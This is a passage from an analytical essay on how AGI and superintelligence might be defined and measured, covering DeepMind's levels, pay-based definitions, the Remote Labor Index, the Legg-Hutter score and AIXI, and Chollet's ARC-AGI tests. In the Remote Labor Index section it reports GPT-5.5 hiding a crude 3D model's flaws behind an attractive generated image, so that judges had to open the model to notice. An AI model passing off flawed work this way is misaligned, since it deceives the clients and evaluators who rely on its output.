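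Comparing machines with skilled adults is sensible because, as Todd notes, employers don't hire people at random. The definition is weakest on generality. It requires a system to reach a given level of performance on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or specify the proportion. They expect the proportion to be very high, though probably not 100%.

A machine's level can depend heavily on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a machine is superhuman at 92 out of 100 tasks, competent at 4 and worse than an unskilled person at 4. If "most" means 90%, the machine is a superintelligence. If it means 95%, the machine is a Competent AGI, and if it means 97%, it doesn't even reach Emerging. A machine that performed at the same level on every task would get the same rating under all three thresholds, but existing machines perform at different levels on different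 tasks.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to replace the two categories, narrow and general, with five degrees of breadth. This would better describe a machine with uneven abilities, but it requires more boundaries, and each one still needs a list of tasks. Sarma and colleagues point out that a definition requiring human expert level on all tasks stays coherent however uneven the machine's abilities are. But under that definition, the machine's weakest ability determines whether it is an AGI, so a machine that outdid every scientist but couldn't judge whether a melody was in tune would not qualify.

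Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting a machine's percentile separately for ten faculties rather than using a single level. There is evidently no single list of faculties that follows from psychology, since theirs differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues add attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition, and leave out mathematics and speed.

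One pattern they single out is a machine that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. At least half of people would fail this test, because half are below the median in any one faculty. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Human scores are correlated, so the real share is higher, but the test is still much stricter than matching the median person.

A standard of beating everyone is harder to define precisely, because the best score in a sample depends on who is in it. A machine that beats 1,000 volunteers may lose to the next one. Burnell and colleagues similarly say they use the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate.

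*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level", arguing that people vary too much to provide a reference point and are not formally general. A definition can meet the first objection by specifying the sample of people, as Burnell and colleagues do. The second objection does not apply to a definition that only requires a machine to match people, however general they are.

### Ten thousand experts in 2010

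A second Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher standard for superintelligence. It requires an ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually everything that people do or care about. One example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. The machine has to do reliably better than the group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition uses groups partly because one AI may run as millions of copies, which makes it hard to say what a fair comparison with an individual person would be.

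Genewein and colleagues fix the starting technology at 2010 because tools and education keep making people more capable. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach a few hundred years ago, without necessarily being more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues worry that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, so no machine could count as better than people. They judge that experts starting from 2010 technology could not do this within ten years.

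Fixing the date stops the standard from moving, but nobody can run the comparison, because it requires 20,000 experts who know nothing discovered after 2010. History provides only rough substitutes. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Theorists had relied on the conjecture for about 25 years, so on this problem the machines did better than a decade of human research. But there were far fewer than 10,000 theorists, nobody coordinated them, and many weren't looking for a refutation.

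Fixing the date also makes the definition somewhat less similar to the concept it is meant to capture. In 2060, a machine might be superintelligent by the 2010 standard and still do worse than an ordinary engineering firm with 2060 software. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine that designs better machines than its contemporaries do, so the moving standard is the right one for that purpose.

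Genewein and colleagues define AGI less carefully. They equate it with Competent AGI but also describe it as the median performance of today's humans. Morris and colleagues defined Competent AGI by the median *skilled* adult, which is a much higher bar for uncommon skills. The median adult can't translate Hungarian at all, so a machine with only a tourist's phrasebook would meet the first bar but not the second. "Today's humans" also has no fixed date, so the AGI bar will rise while the ASI bar stays the same.

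Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a machine is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected it because people might keep contributing long after the AI had passed the 2010 experts, in which case the bar could be far higher. They also thought it would mislead readers, because even a machine that needed no help with thinking would need people to direct it towards results that people want.

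These are fair reasons, but the rejected version has the advantage of being testable. Researchers could give a task to the machine alone, then to the machine with experts, and see whether the experts helped. This version also doesn't depend on an imaginary workforce or a date. It would need an extra condition, though, because a machine that failed at every task, with or without experts, would otherwise qualify.

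Genewein and colleagues don't think they need a sharp line between AGI and ASI. They use the Legg-Hutter score, which measures intelligence on a continuous scale. They argue that if ASI is far enough above AGI on that scale, one can discuss how to get from one to the other without knowing exactly where either begins.

This is reasonable for a report about technical routes. The Automated Coder forecasts also support it, since a much higher threshold barely changed the predicted date. But that worked because the forecasters were tracking one quantity that they could estimate. Nobody can compute a Legg-Hutter score, and Genewein and colleagues accept that real machines may remain better than people at some tasks and worse at others even if the score rises smoothly. Contracts and laws also need a specific threshold even when the scale is continuous, as when voting laws set a minimum age.

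### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like the focus on what a system can do, but object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value. They also think the wording implies that a system must be in use to count as AGI, even though legal or ethical concerns might prevent the use of a capable system.

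"Most" is ambiguous here too, because it can refer to the number of jobs or the value of the work. In an economy of 70 cleaners who earn $20,000 each and 30 programmers who earn $100,000 each, a machine that can do only the programming does 30% of the jobs but 68% of the work by value. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, avoids this ambiguity in his test for "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI. An AI passes if employers, without knowing what it was, would hire it for half of all jobs weighted by pay (Fletcher and Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*).

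Weighting by money also makes the standard shift as prices change. If the machine cuts the price of programming by 90%, programming falls to 18% of the economy's value, and the machine stops qualifying because it no longer does most of the valuable work. Fixing the weights at one year's prices would prevent this, much as the 2010 date does for technology.

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used $100 billion in profits as the criterion for AGI in their partnership. This is the simplest of these definitions, and accountants could apply it, but it has almost nothing to do with general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone makes billions without being intelligent. A company could also build a machine that did everything a person can and lose money by giving it away. Fletcher and Khan add that independent experts have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that tying money to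 a threshold may give the companies a reason to delay and be vague. Microsoft would have a motive to dispute the date, because it reportedly loses its claim on OpenAI's technology once AGI arrives.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, offer a measurement instead of a definition. They collected 240 projects, including 3D models, advertisements and architectural plans, that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

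The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the figure at 15.8% by mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. With about 240 projects, the margin of error on this figure is around 6 points either way, so the rise is far too large to be chance. Some of the rise up to mid-2026 may have come from the Center for AI Safety giving the newer models professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

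The index compares each machine's work with a finished piece of human work, so its baseline is fixed and doesn't require imagining a workforce. The index is also fairly exact, since judges agree more than 94% of the time, but it is expensive to run. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that hid the flaws, which a judge has to open the 3D model to notice.

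The index is too narrow to stand in for "most economically valuable work". It covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, and leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores would not imply the full automation of digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The index also counts every project equally, whatever its price. A machine that completed only the cheaper half would score 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the money, because the median price is $200 and the mean is $633.

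The score also doesn't show which projects a machine can do. In coding, work that takes people longer tends to be harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern across the index. The models it tested took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

The index can still cast doubt on loose claims about AGI. GPT-6 Astra, the model that led Brockman to think OpenAI had reached AGI, completed about 21% of the projects, according to Anthropic's figures. The projects are not a fair sample of the whole economy, but a model that fails so many of them is hard to reconcile with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

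## Can intelligence be defined as average success over all computable tasks?

Anyone who defines AGI by comparison with people has to choose the people, their tools and a list of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid all these choices by taking an informal definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and defining each part mathematically. The result is the Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as their scale for AGI and ASI.

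### Building the score

Legg and Hutter model the agent as a policy π, a rule that picks the next action from the history so far, and the environment as a similar rule μ that produces the next observation and reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar for a right answer. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins might be biased, a policy that counts heads and adjusts its guess will do better. The rewards convey the goal, so the same agent can face any number of different goals without anyone explaining them.

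The next term is *V*(π, μ), the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. This total depends on how many rounds are counted. Suppose a steady agent earns 0.9 in every round, while an explorer earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds and 1 a round after that. The steady agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone must choose that rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, such as a game that gives at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on. *V* then always lies between 0 and 1.

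Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" to be every environment that a program can simulate, including random ones if a program can compute the probabilities. No known law of physics falls outside this class. But the class is infinite, so the environments can't all count equally, and they used Occam's razor to weight them. Someone taking an intelligence test might be asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that preferring the simpler rule is part of what people mean by intelligence, so the measure should favour agents that do it.

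They therefore gave each environment the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)), where *K*(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description on the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight. The score is the weighted sum over all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

No program may be the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

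The weights are the most disputed part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number-sequence example shows that people reward simple answers in tests, not that simple environments deserve exponentially more weight in a measure of ability.

The score ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly. So does Deep Blue, the chess computer, because it can only play chess, which has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation. An agent that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still, since it can learn to climb a playground slide, which gives no reward at first, for the larger reward of sliding down. Legg and Hutter don't know where people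 would rank, and think that some learning algorithms might score not far below them.

The rankings are less sensible near the top. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimate in *Measuring universal intelligence* that about 16 environments, those with a complexity of 4 bits or less, would have about 95% of the weight. All other environments, including chess and all of science, share the remaining 5%. Suppose one agent scores 1 in those 16 environments and 0 in all others, while a second scores 0.9 everywhere. The first agent gets the higher overall score, about 0.95 to 0.9, even though it succeeds only at trivial tasks. This definition gives hard problems almost no influence, but a definition of superintelligence needs to separate agents by how they handle them.

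### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction keeps every program whose output agrees with the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−length). The probability of a digit coming next is the total weight of the programs that predict it, divided by the total weight of all the remaining programs. Suppose only two programs fit the data: a 5-bit program that outputs 1 next and an 8-bit program that outputs 0. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the next digit is 1 with probability 8/9. If the next digit is 0, Solomonoff induction discards the 5-bit program.

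If some program of *K* bits generates the data, a predictor that always chooses the digit with more weight behind it makes at most *K* mistakes. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because at least that much was on programs that have just failed. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after *m* mistakes at most 2^(−*m*) is left. The program that generates the data never fails and keeps its weight of 2^(−*K*), so *m* can't exceed *K*. For example, a predictor facing a 100-bit rule makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. On another reference machine the same rule might take 130 bits, which would raise the limit to 130 mistakes.

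*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) extended the idea from predicting to acting. Its agent, AIXI, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as before. It shifts weight towards the hypotheses that fit what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the earlier example of a gambling machine whose levers pay with probability 0.8 and 0.3, an agent that starts with odds of 9 to 1 that lever A is the good one pulls A. If A fails twice in a row, the odds fall to 18 to 7 and then to 36 to 49, so the agent switches to B.

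AIXI has the maximum Legg-Hutter score almost by definition. The score is the reward an agent can expect if it doesn't know which environment it is in and gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−*K*), and AIXI is designed to maximise that reward. In particular environments, it can still do worse than a less intelligent agent. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note until the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. A player who has learned that yes wins money will therefore die, while one who never noticed the pattern may survive.

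Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This result is weaker than it sounds. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a Pareto optimal agent can still do badly on Earth, where an agent with built-in knowledge of roads would drive a car far better than AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments are included. Wherever two policies first differ, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever for one policy's choice and 0 forever for the other's. No policy can therefore do at least as well as another in every environment, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

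AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have brought, so it may never find the best policy. Researchers have designed an agent with extra exploration that approaches the best possible average reward in every computable environment. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer affect its reward.

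### The top of the scale

Genewein and colleagues put AIXI at the upper end of their scale, beyond ASI. They call this endpoint Universal AI and expect real systems to approach it but never reach it. They say they use the score to show what happens as one judges machines on larger and larger classes of tasks, and don't mean it literally.

Used this way, AIXI sets a limit on how much any agent can learn from a given amount of data, averaged over all computable environments. A large neural network may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI must eventually do better as the set grows broader. AIXI is a learning method, so a fair comparison would set it against a network's design and training procedure, or let it start with the same training data as the finished network.

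They also say that training a model to predict text from the whole internet resembles a limited version of Solomonoff induction, and that adding planning on top resembles AIXI. They think this is some reason to believe current methods could reach ASI, but say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

AIXI marks the top of the scale, but nobody has worked out the score of a person or a group of experts, so nobody knows how far below AIXI they fall. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defends a graded measure on the grounds that any threshold would be arbitrary, but without a threshold nobody can say where superintelligence begins. AIXI is also a strange model for machines that will operate among others like themselves. It considers only environments that a program can compute, and no program can compute what AIXI does, so it can't reason about itself or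 another AIXI. Recent work extends the theory to agents that can reason about themselves and others like them.

### Changing the reference machine

All of this depends on the reference machine used to measure program length. For example, suppose one environment rewards repeating the last action, another rewards alternating between two actions, and a third rewards following a longer pattern. Their shortest programs take 2, 3 and 5 bits respectively on machine *U*, but 3, 2 and 5 bits on machine *U*′, because *U*′ has a shorter instruction for alternating than for repeating.

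| Environment | Value for agent A | Value for agent B | Weight on *U* | Weight on *U*′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Alternate | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Longer pattern | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

On *U*, agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.253, and agent B scores about 0.216. On *U*′, A drops to about 0.166 and B rises to about 0.291. The agents' behavior hasn't changed, and both machines are legitimate choices, but B now ranks as the more intelligent agent.

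Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change in this way. Their first defence is that the change has a limit. If no environment's complexity moves by more than *c* bits, no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^*c*, and neither does any score. But one agent's score might fall by the full factor while the other's rises by it, so a lead is certain to survive only if the higher score is more than 4^*c* times the lower. For the single bit in the example, the higher score would have to be more than four times the lower, and A's lead on *U* was only 17%. For 10 bits, the required ratio is about a million. A program that translates between two practical programming languages takes far more than 10 bits, so the guarantee is of little use in practice.

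They also expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. That may be true, but it has not been proved. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, states that AIXI cannot have a theorem like the one that limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine.

### An agent that never finds out

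Leike and Hutter showed how bad a choice of universal machine can be. Their construction works for any computable policy, even a foolish one such as doing nothing. It adds one environment, a trap, to the usual mixture of environments. The trap behaves exactly like the usual mixture as long as the agent follows the foolish policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The trap gets 100 times as much weight as everything else combined, and some universal machine produces weights like these.

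An AIXI that uses this machine has almost no reason to depart from the policy. Departing earns nothing if the trap is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 that way. It also never gathers evidence against the trap, because the trap and the usual mixture produce the same observations for an agent that follows the policy. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

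Their example from prediction is a policy that gets one digit in three right. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, an AIXI that gives weight to long-term reward also gets a third of the digits right, while tossing a coin would get half right. More generally, an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another machine's scale. Conversely, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives that policy a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the agent has a fixed lifespan, some machine gives all policies the same score.

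Solomonoff induction doesn't have this problem because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so a bad starting assumption leads to only a limited number of mistakes. An agent, however, doesn't see what reward the other lever would have given. Leike and Hutter, the second of whom invented AIXI, conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the reference machine.

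### Natural machines and narrower tasks

One can object that a machine with a built-in trap is contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that it should count as unnatural. But it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to do so by giving each machine a probability based on how easily other machines can simulate it, but he proved that no stable set of probabilities exists.

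One could instead require short translators in both directions between the machine and some standard machine, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. The requirement also doesn't exclude traps very well. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic machine from the example takes at most 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction needs to describe little more than the standard machine and the foolish policy, and a policy like doing nothing has a very short description.

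For people who find "all computable tasks" too broad, Genewein and colleagues instead suggest restricting the tasks to those of current and future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI. A softer version keeps every task but gives more weight to the interesting ones by choosing a suitable reference machine. Someone would then have to decide what people care about, and the measure would lose its independence from human concerns, which was its main attraction over tests such as those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

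Researchers could agree on a reference machine by convention, as people once agreed on the length of a metre, and the score would then be exact. But unlike a change from metres to feet, a change of reference machine can alter which of two agents ranks higher. Anyone who claims that a system is superintelligent by its Legg-Hutter score would need to name the machine and justify the choice.

### What nobody can compute

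Even with an agreed machine, nobody can work out the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and each interaction may go on forever. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as "only asymptotically computable". The definition therefore doesn't directly provide a practical test.

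Testing can still put bounds on an agent's score. Suppose that, out of infinitely many environments, only the three in the example have been tested. Their total weight is 13/32, or about 0.41. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so the untested ones can add between 0 and 0.59 to either agent's score. On machine *U*, A's full score must therefore lie between 0.253 and 0.847, and B's between 0.216 and 0.809. These ranges overlap almost completely. To prove that A is ahead, researchers could keep testing until the weight still unaccounted for was smaller than A's lead. It might never get that small, because the true total may be less than 1 and nobody can compute it.

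Using the definition to build an agent is no easier than using it to measure one. Hutter designed a limited version of AIXI that outperforms, in a precise sense he defines, every agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most *t* steps per action. Its computing time grows as *t* × 2^*l*. For a program length of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the factor 2^*l* has 302 digits. Much rougher approximations do run. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, a simple poker game and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules.

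### Rice's theorem

Some people have made the stronger claim that no procedure can decide whether a program is intelligent. They rely on Rice's theorem of 1953. Suppose a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can tell which programs have that property.

No program can correctly determine whether any given program is superintelligent, judging by behaviour alone. Suppose such a checker existed. Given a superintelligent program *S* and any other program *P*, we could build a new program that first runs *P* and, if *P* finishes, behaves exactly like *S*. The new program would be superintelligent if *P* finishes but would never do anything if *P* runs forever, so we could use the checker to determine whether *P* finishes. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that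 no program can solve it in general.

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that intelligence depends on speed as well as behaviour. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a definition with a time limit, because one program can meet the limit while another with identical outputs doesn't. Fox concludes that the question remains open until someone fully defines intelligence.

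The objection doesn't exempt the Legg-Hutter score from Rice's theorem. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out computing time, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Two programs that choose the same actions have the same score, so Rice's theorem covers the property "scores above 0.5", provided some programs have it and a program that never acts doesn't.

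The theorem has limited practical consequences because it only rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, and engineers don't need one. Fox notes that no procedure can recognise every program that solves a problem in NP, yet mathematicians have proved that many particular problems, such as 3-SAT, are in NP. Similarly, someone could prove that a particular machine meets a definition, especially if its designers built it with the proof in mind. If the definition consists of a million tasks with a limit of a billion steps each, anyone with enough computing time can check whether a program meets it by running the program. A time limit alone wouldn't be enough, because a definition that covers infinitely many inputs can still be undecidable.

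### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe were the first to attempt a usable test based on interaction with many environments. Their "anytime" test is meant to work for a person, an ape or a machine, at any speed and any level of ability. The examiner can stop at any time and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

In one illustration, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and has three buttons. Pressing the button that matches the cell earns a banana. A chimpanzee that works out the rule gets a banana every time, while one that always presses the same button gets a banana about a third of the time. The test would use programs to generate many environments of this general form.

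Sampling environments with Legg and Hutter's weights would fail, since a 1-bit environment would turn up about half the time. Many simple environments are also useless for testing because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require that at every point at least two courses of action lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move loses, but it would meet the condition if losing after 45 moves scored better than losing after 25.

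They also limit the number of steps in each environment and replace *K* with the length of the program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time. A 20-bit environment that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. This measure can be computed, although doing so may take a very long time, and it excludes environments that would make the subject wait for hours. The test then adapts to the subject, so that a capable one doesn't spend the session on trivial tasks.

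These changes answer most of the practical objections, but they produce a different definition rather than an estimate of the Legg-Hutter score. The new definition gives complex environments more weight and excludes whole classes of environment. That is probably an improvement, because performance on hard problems has so little effect on the original score. The new definition still requires a choice of reference machine, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn that this choice heavily affects results from very small environments.

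Another risk is that a test measures only part of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test asked people to continue letter sequences of known complexity, such as "a, d, g, j", where the next letter is m. Their scores correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers then found that fairly simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as a sign that the C-test, too, had this problem. Interactive environments are harder to game, because an agent has to plan as well as spot patterns, and an examiner can generate new environments for every session so that nobody can memorise the answers.

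## Should intelligence be defined by how efficiently a system learns?

The Legg-Hutter score depends only on how much reward an agent earns, so an agent that works out how to play a game gets no more credit than one whose designer built in the right moves. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that anyone who knows a task in advance can make a system skilled at it by building in knowledge or supplying endless training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two people with similar knowledge practise an unfamiliar game for the same time, the one who ends up playing better is more intelligent.

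### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet separates the learner from the program it produces for a particular task. When a neural network is trained to play a game, for example, the training procedure is the learner and the finished network is the program. The learner uses feedback from some situations to produce the program, which must then handle new ones.

The definition uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x* | *y*), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when it receives *y* for free. Let *S* be the shortest program that does well enough in the new situations, and let *L* be the learner before any practice. The learner's priors are the share of the solution that it already contains:

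*P* = (*K*(*S*) − *K*(*S* | *L*)) / *K*(*S*)

Experience, *E*, is the relevant new information that the learner receives. At each step of practice, Chollet counts how many bits of the missing part of the solution the new data supplies, then adds up the counts and divides the total by *K*(*S*). Useless data adds nothing to *E*, but if the learner forgets a lesson and has to be taught it again, that information is counted again.

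Generalisation difficulty measures how far the new situations differ from practice. If *T* is the shortest program that would have been perfect in practice, then

*G* = *K*(*S* | *T*, *L*) / *K*(*S*)

Chollet describes *G* in prose as the share of the solution that *T* and *L* explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained. Each task's contribution to the learner's intelligence is *G* / (*P* + *E*) multiplied by the skill the learner reaches and the value of that skill. The final score is the average contribution over tasks, adjusted for how often practice succeeds. Here is how four learners might compare on a task whose solution takes 1,000 bits, leaving out the value and skill terms.

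| Learner | Bits known at the start | Bits gained in practice | Bits still unexplained by *T* and *L* | *G* / (*P* + *E*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 200 | 800 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Forgetful | 200 | 2,300 | 500 | 0.2 |
| Mostly preprogrammed | 700 | 300 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Fully preprogrammed | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*T*, the simplest program that fits the practice data, can fail on later data. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but mislabels the next one, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A program may therefore need more bits to handle new situations than to fit the practice data.

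The definition departs most from ordinary usage in the last row of the table, where a machine with every human skill built in scores zero, however well it performs. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also works whether the machine learned to design machines or had that skill from the start.

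Chollet considers tasks that matter to people rather than all computable tasks. The "no free lunch" theorem says that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can only be good for some range of problems. Human intelligence is specialised too. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points at a glance, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb. Chollet therefore calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for AGI in an absolute sense. Restricting the tasks avoids giving most of the weight to trivial environments, but someone has to decide which tasks matter and by how much.

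The formula also assumes a fixed reference machine, and nobody can compute *K*. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for building tests, and those tests have had far more influence than it has.

### From the formula to the puzzles

The first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), was published with the definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. To control for priors, the puzzles require only knowledge that people are thought to have from birth or soon after, such as the idea that objects persist, counting small numbers, and basic geometry. To control for experience, every puzzle is different and has only a few examples.

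This worked well for a while. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. Language models that answer without reasoning first were still doing badly in March 2026, whatever their size. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do reason first, were the first language models to make real progress. The foundation runs the tests, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but these results are good evidence that the definition was fruitful in Carnap's sense, because a test built on it separated two kinds of system that many other benchmarks did not.

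The controls then began to fail. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC number codes for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results millions of times. The model then gains its skill from large amounts of training data, which Chollet had designed the test to prevent.

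*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Another entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), scored 87% on the public leaderboard using an open language model on four modest graphics cards. Its agents write programs that transform the grids, then test the programs on the examples. Chollet had sketched a solver of roughly this kind in 2019, but with a hand-built programming language instead of a language model.

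### ARC-AGI-3

In 2019 Chollet suggested a better test, in which the solver could experiment and would be scored on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is close to this. It consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid, which the player controls with a few keys and clicks. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people also playing the game for the first time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

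The designers still use a little algorithmic information theory to check that games are new. They write a program to solve each of two games, then look for one program that solves both. If the joint program is at least 50% shorter than the two separate ones combined, the games are probably too similar. For example, two games with 1,000-character solutions would fail the check if a single 1,000-character program could solve both.

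The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Frontier models fell far short of this standard on the games in March, but by November one had a perfect score.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best frontier models | Under 1% | None reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
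| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026) argued in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the software around the model was responsible for the score. Memory clearly made a large difference, but preserving a model's own reasoning adds no information about a game beyond what the model had already worked out. People take the test with their memories intact, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison.

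### What a solved test leaves open

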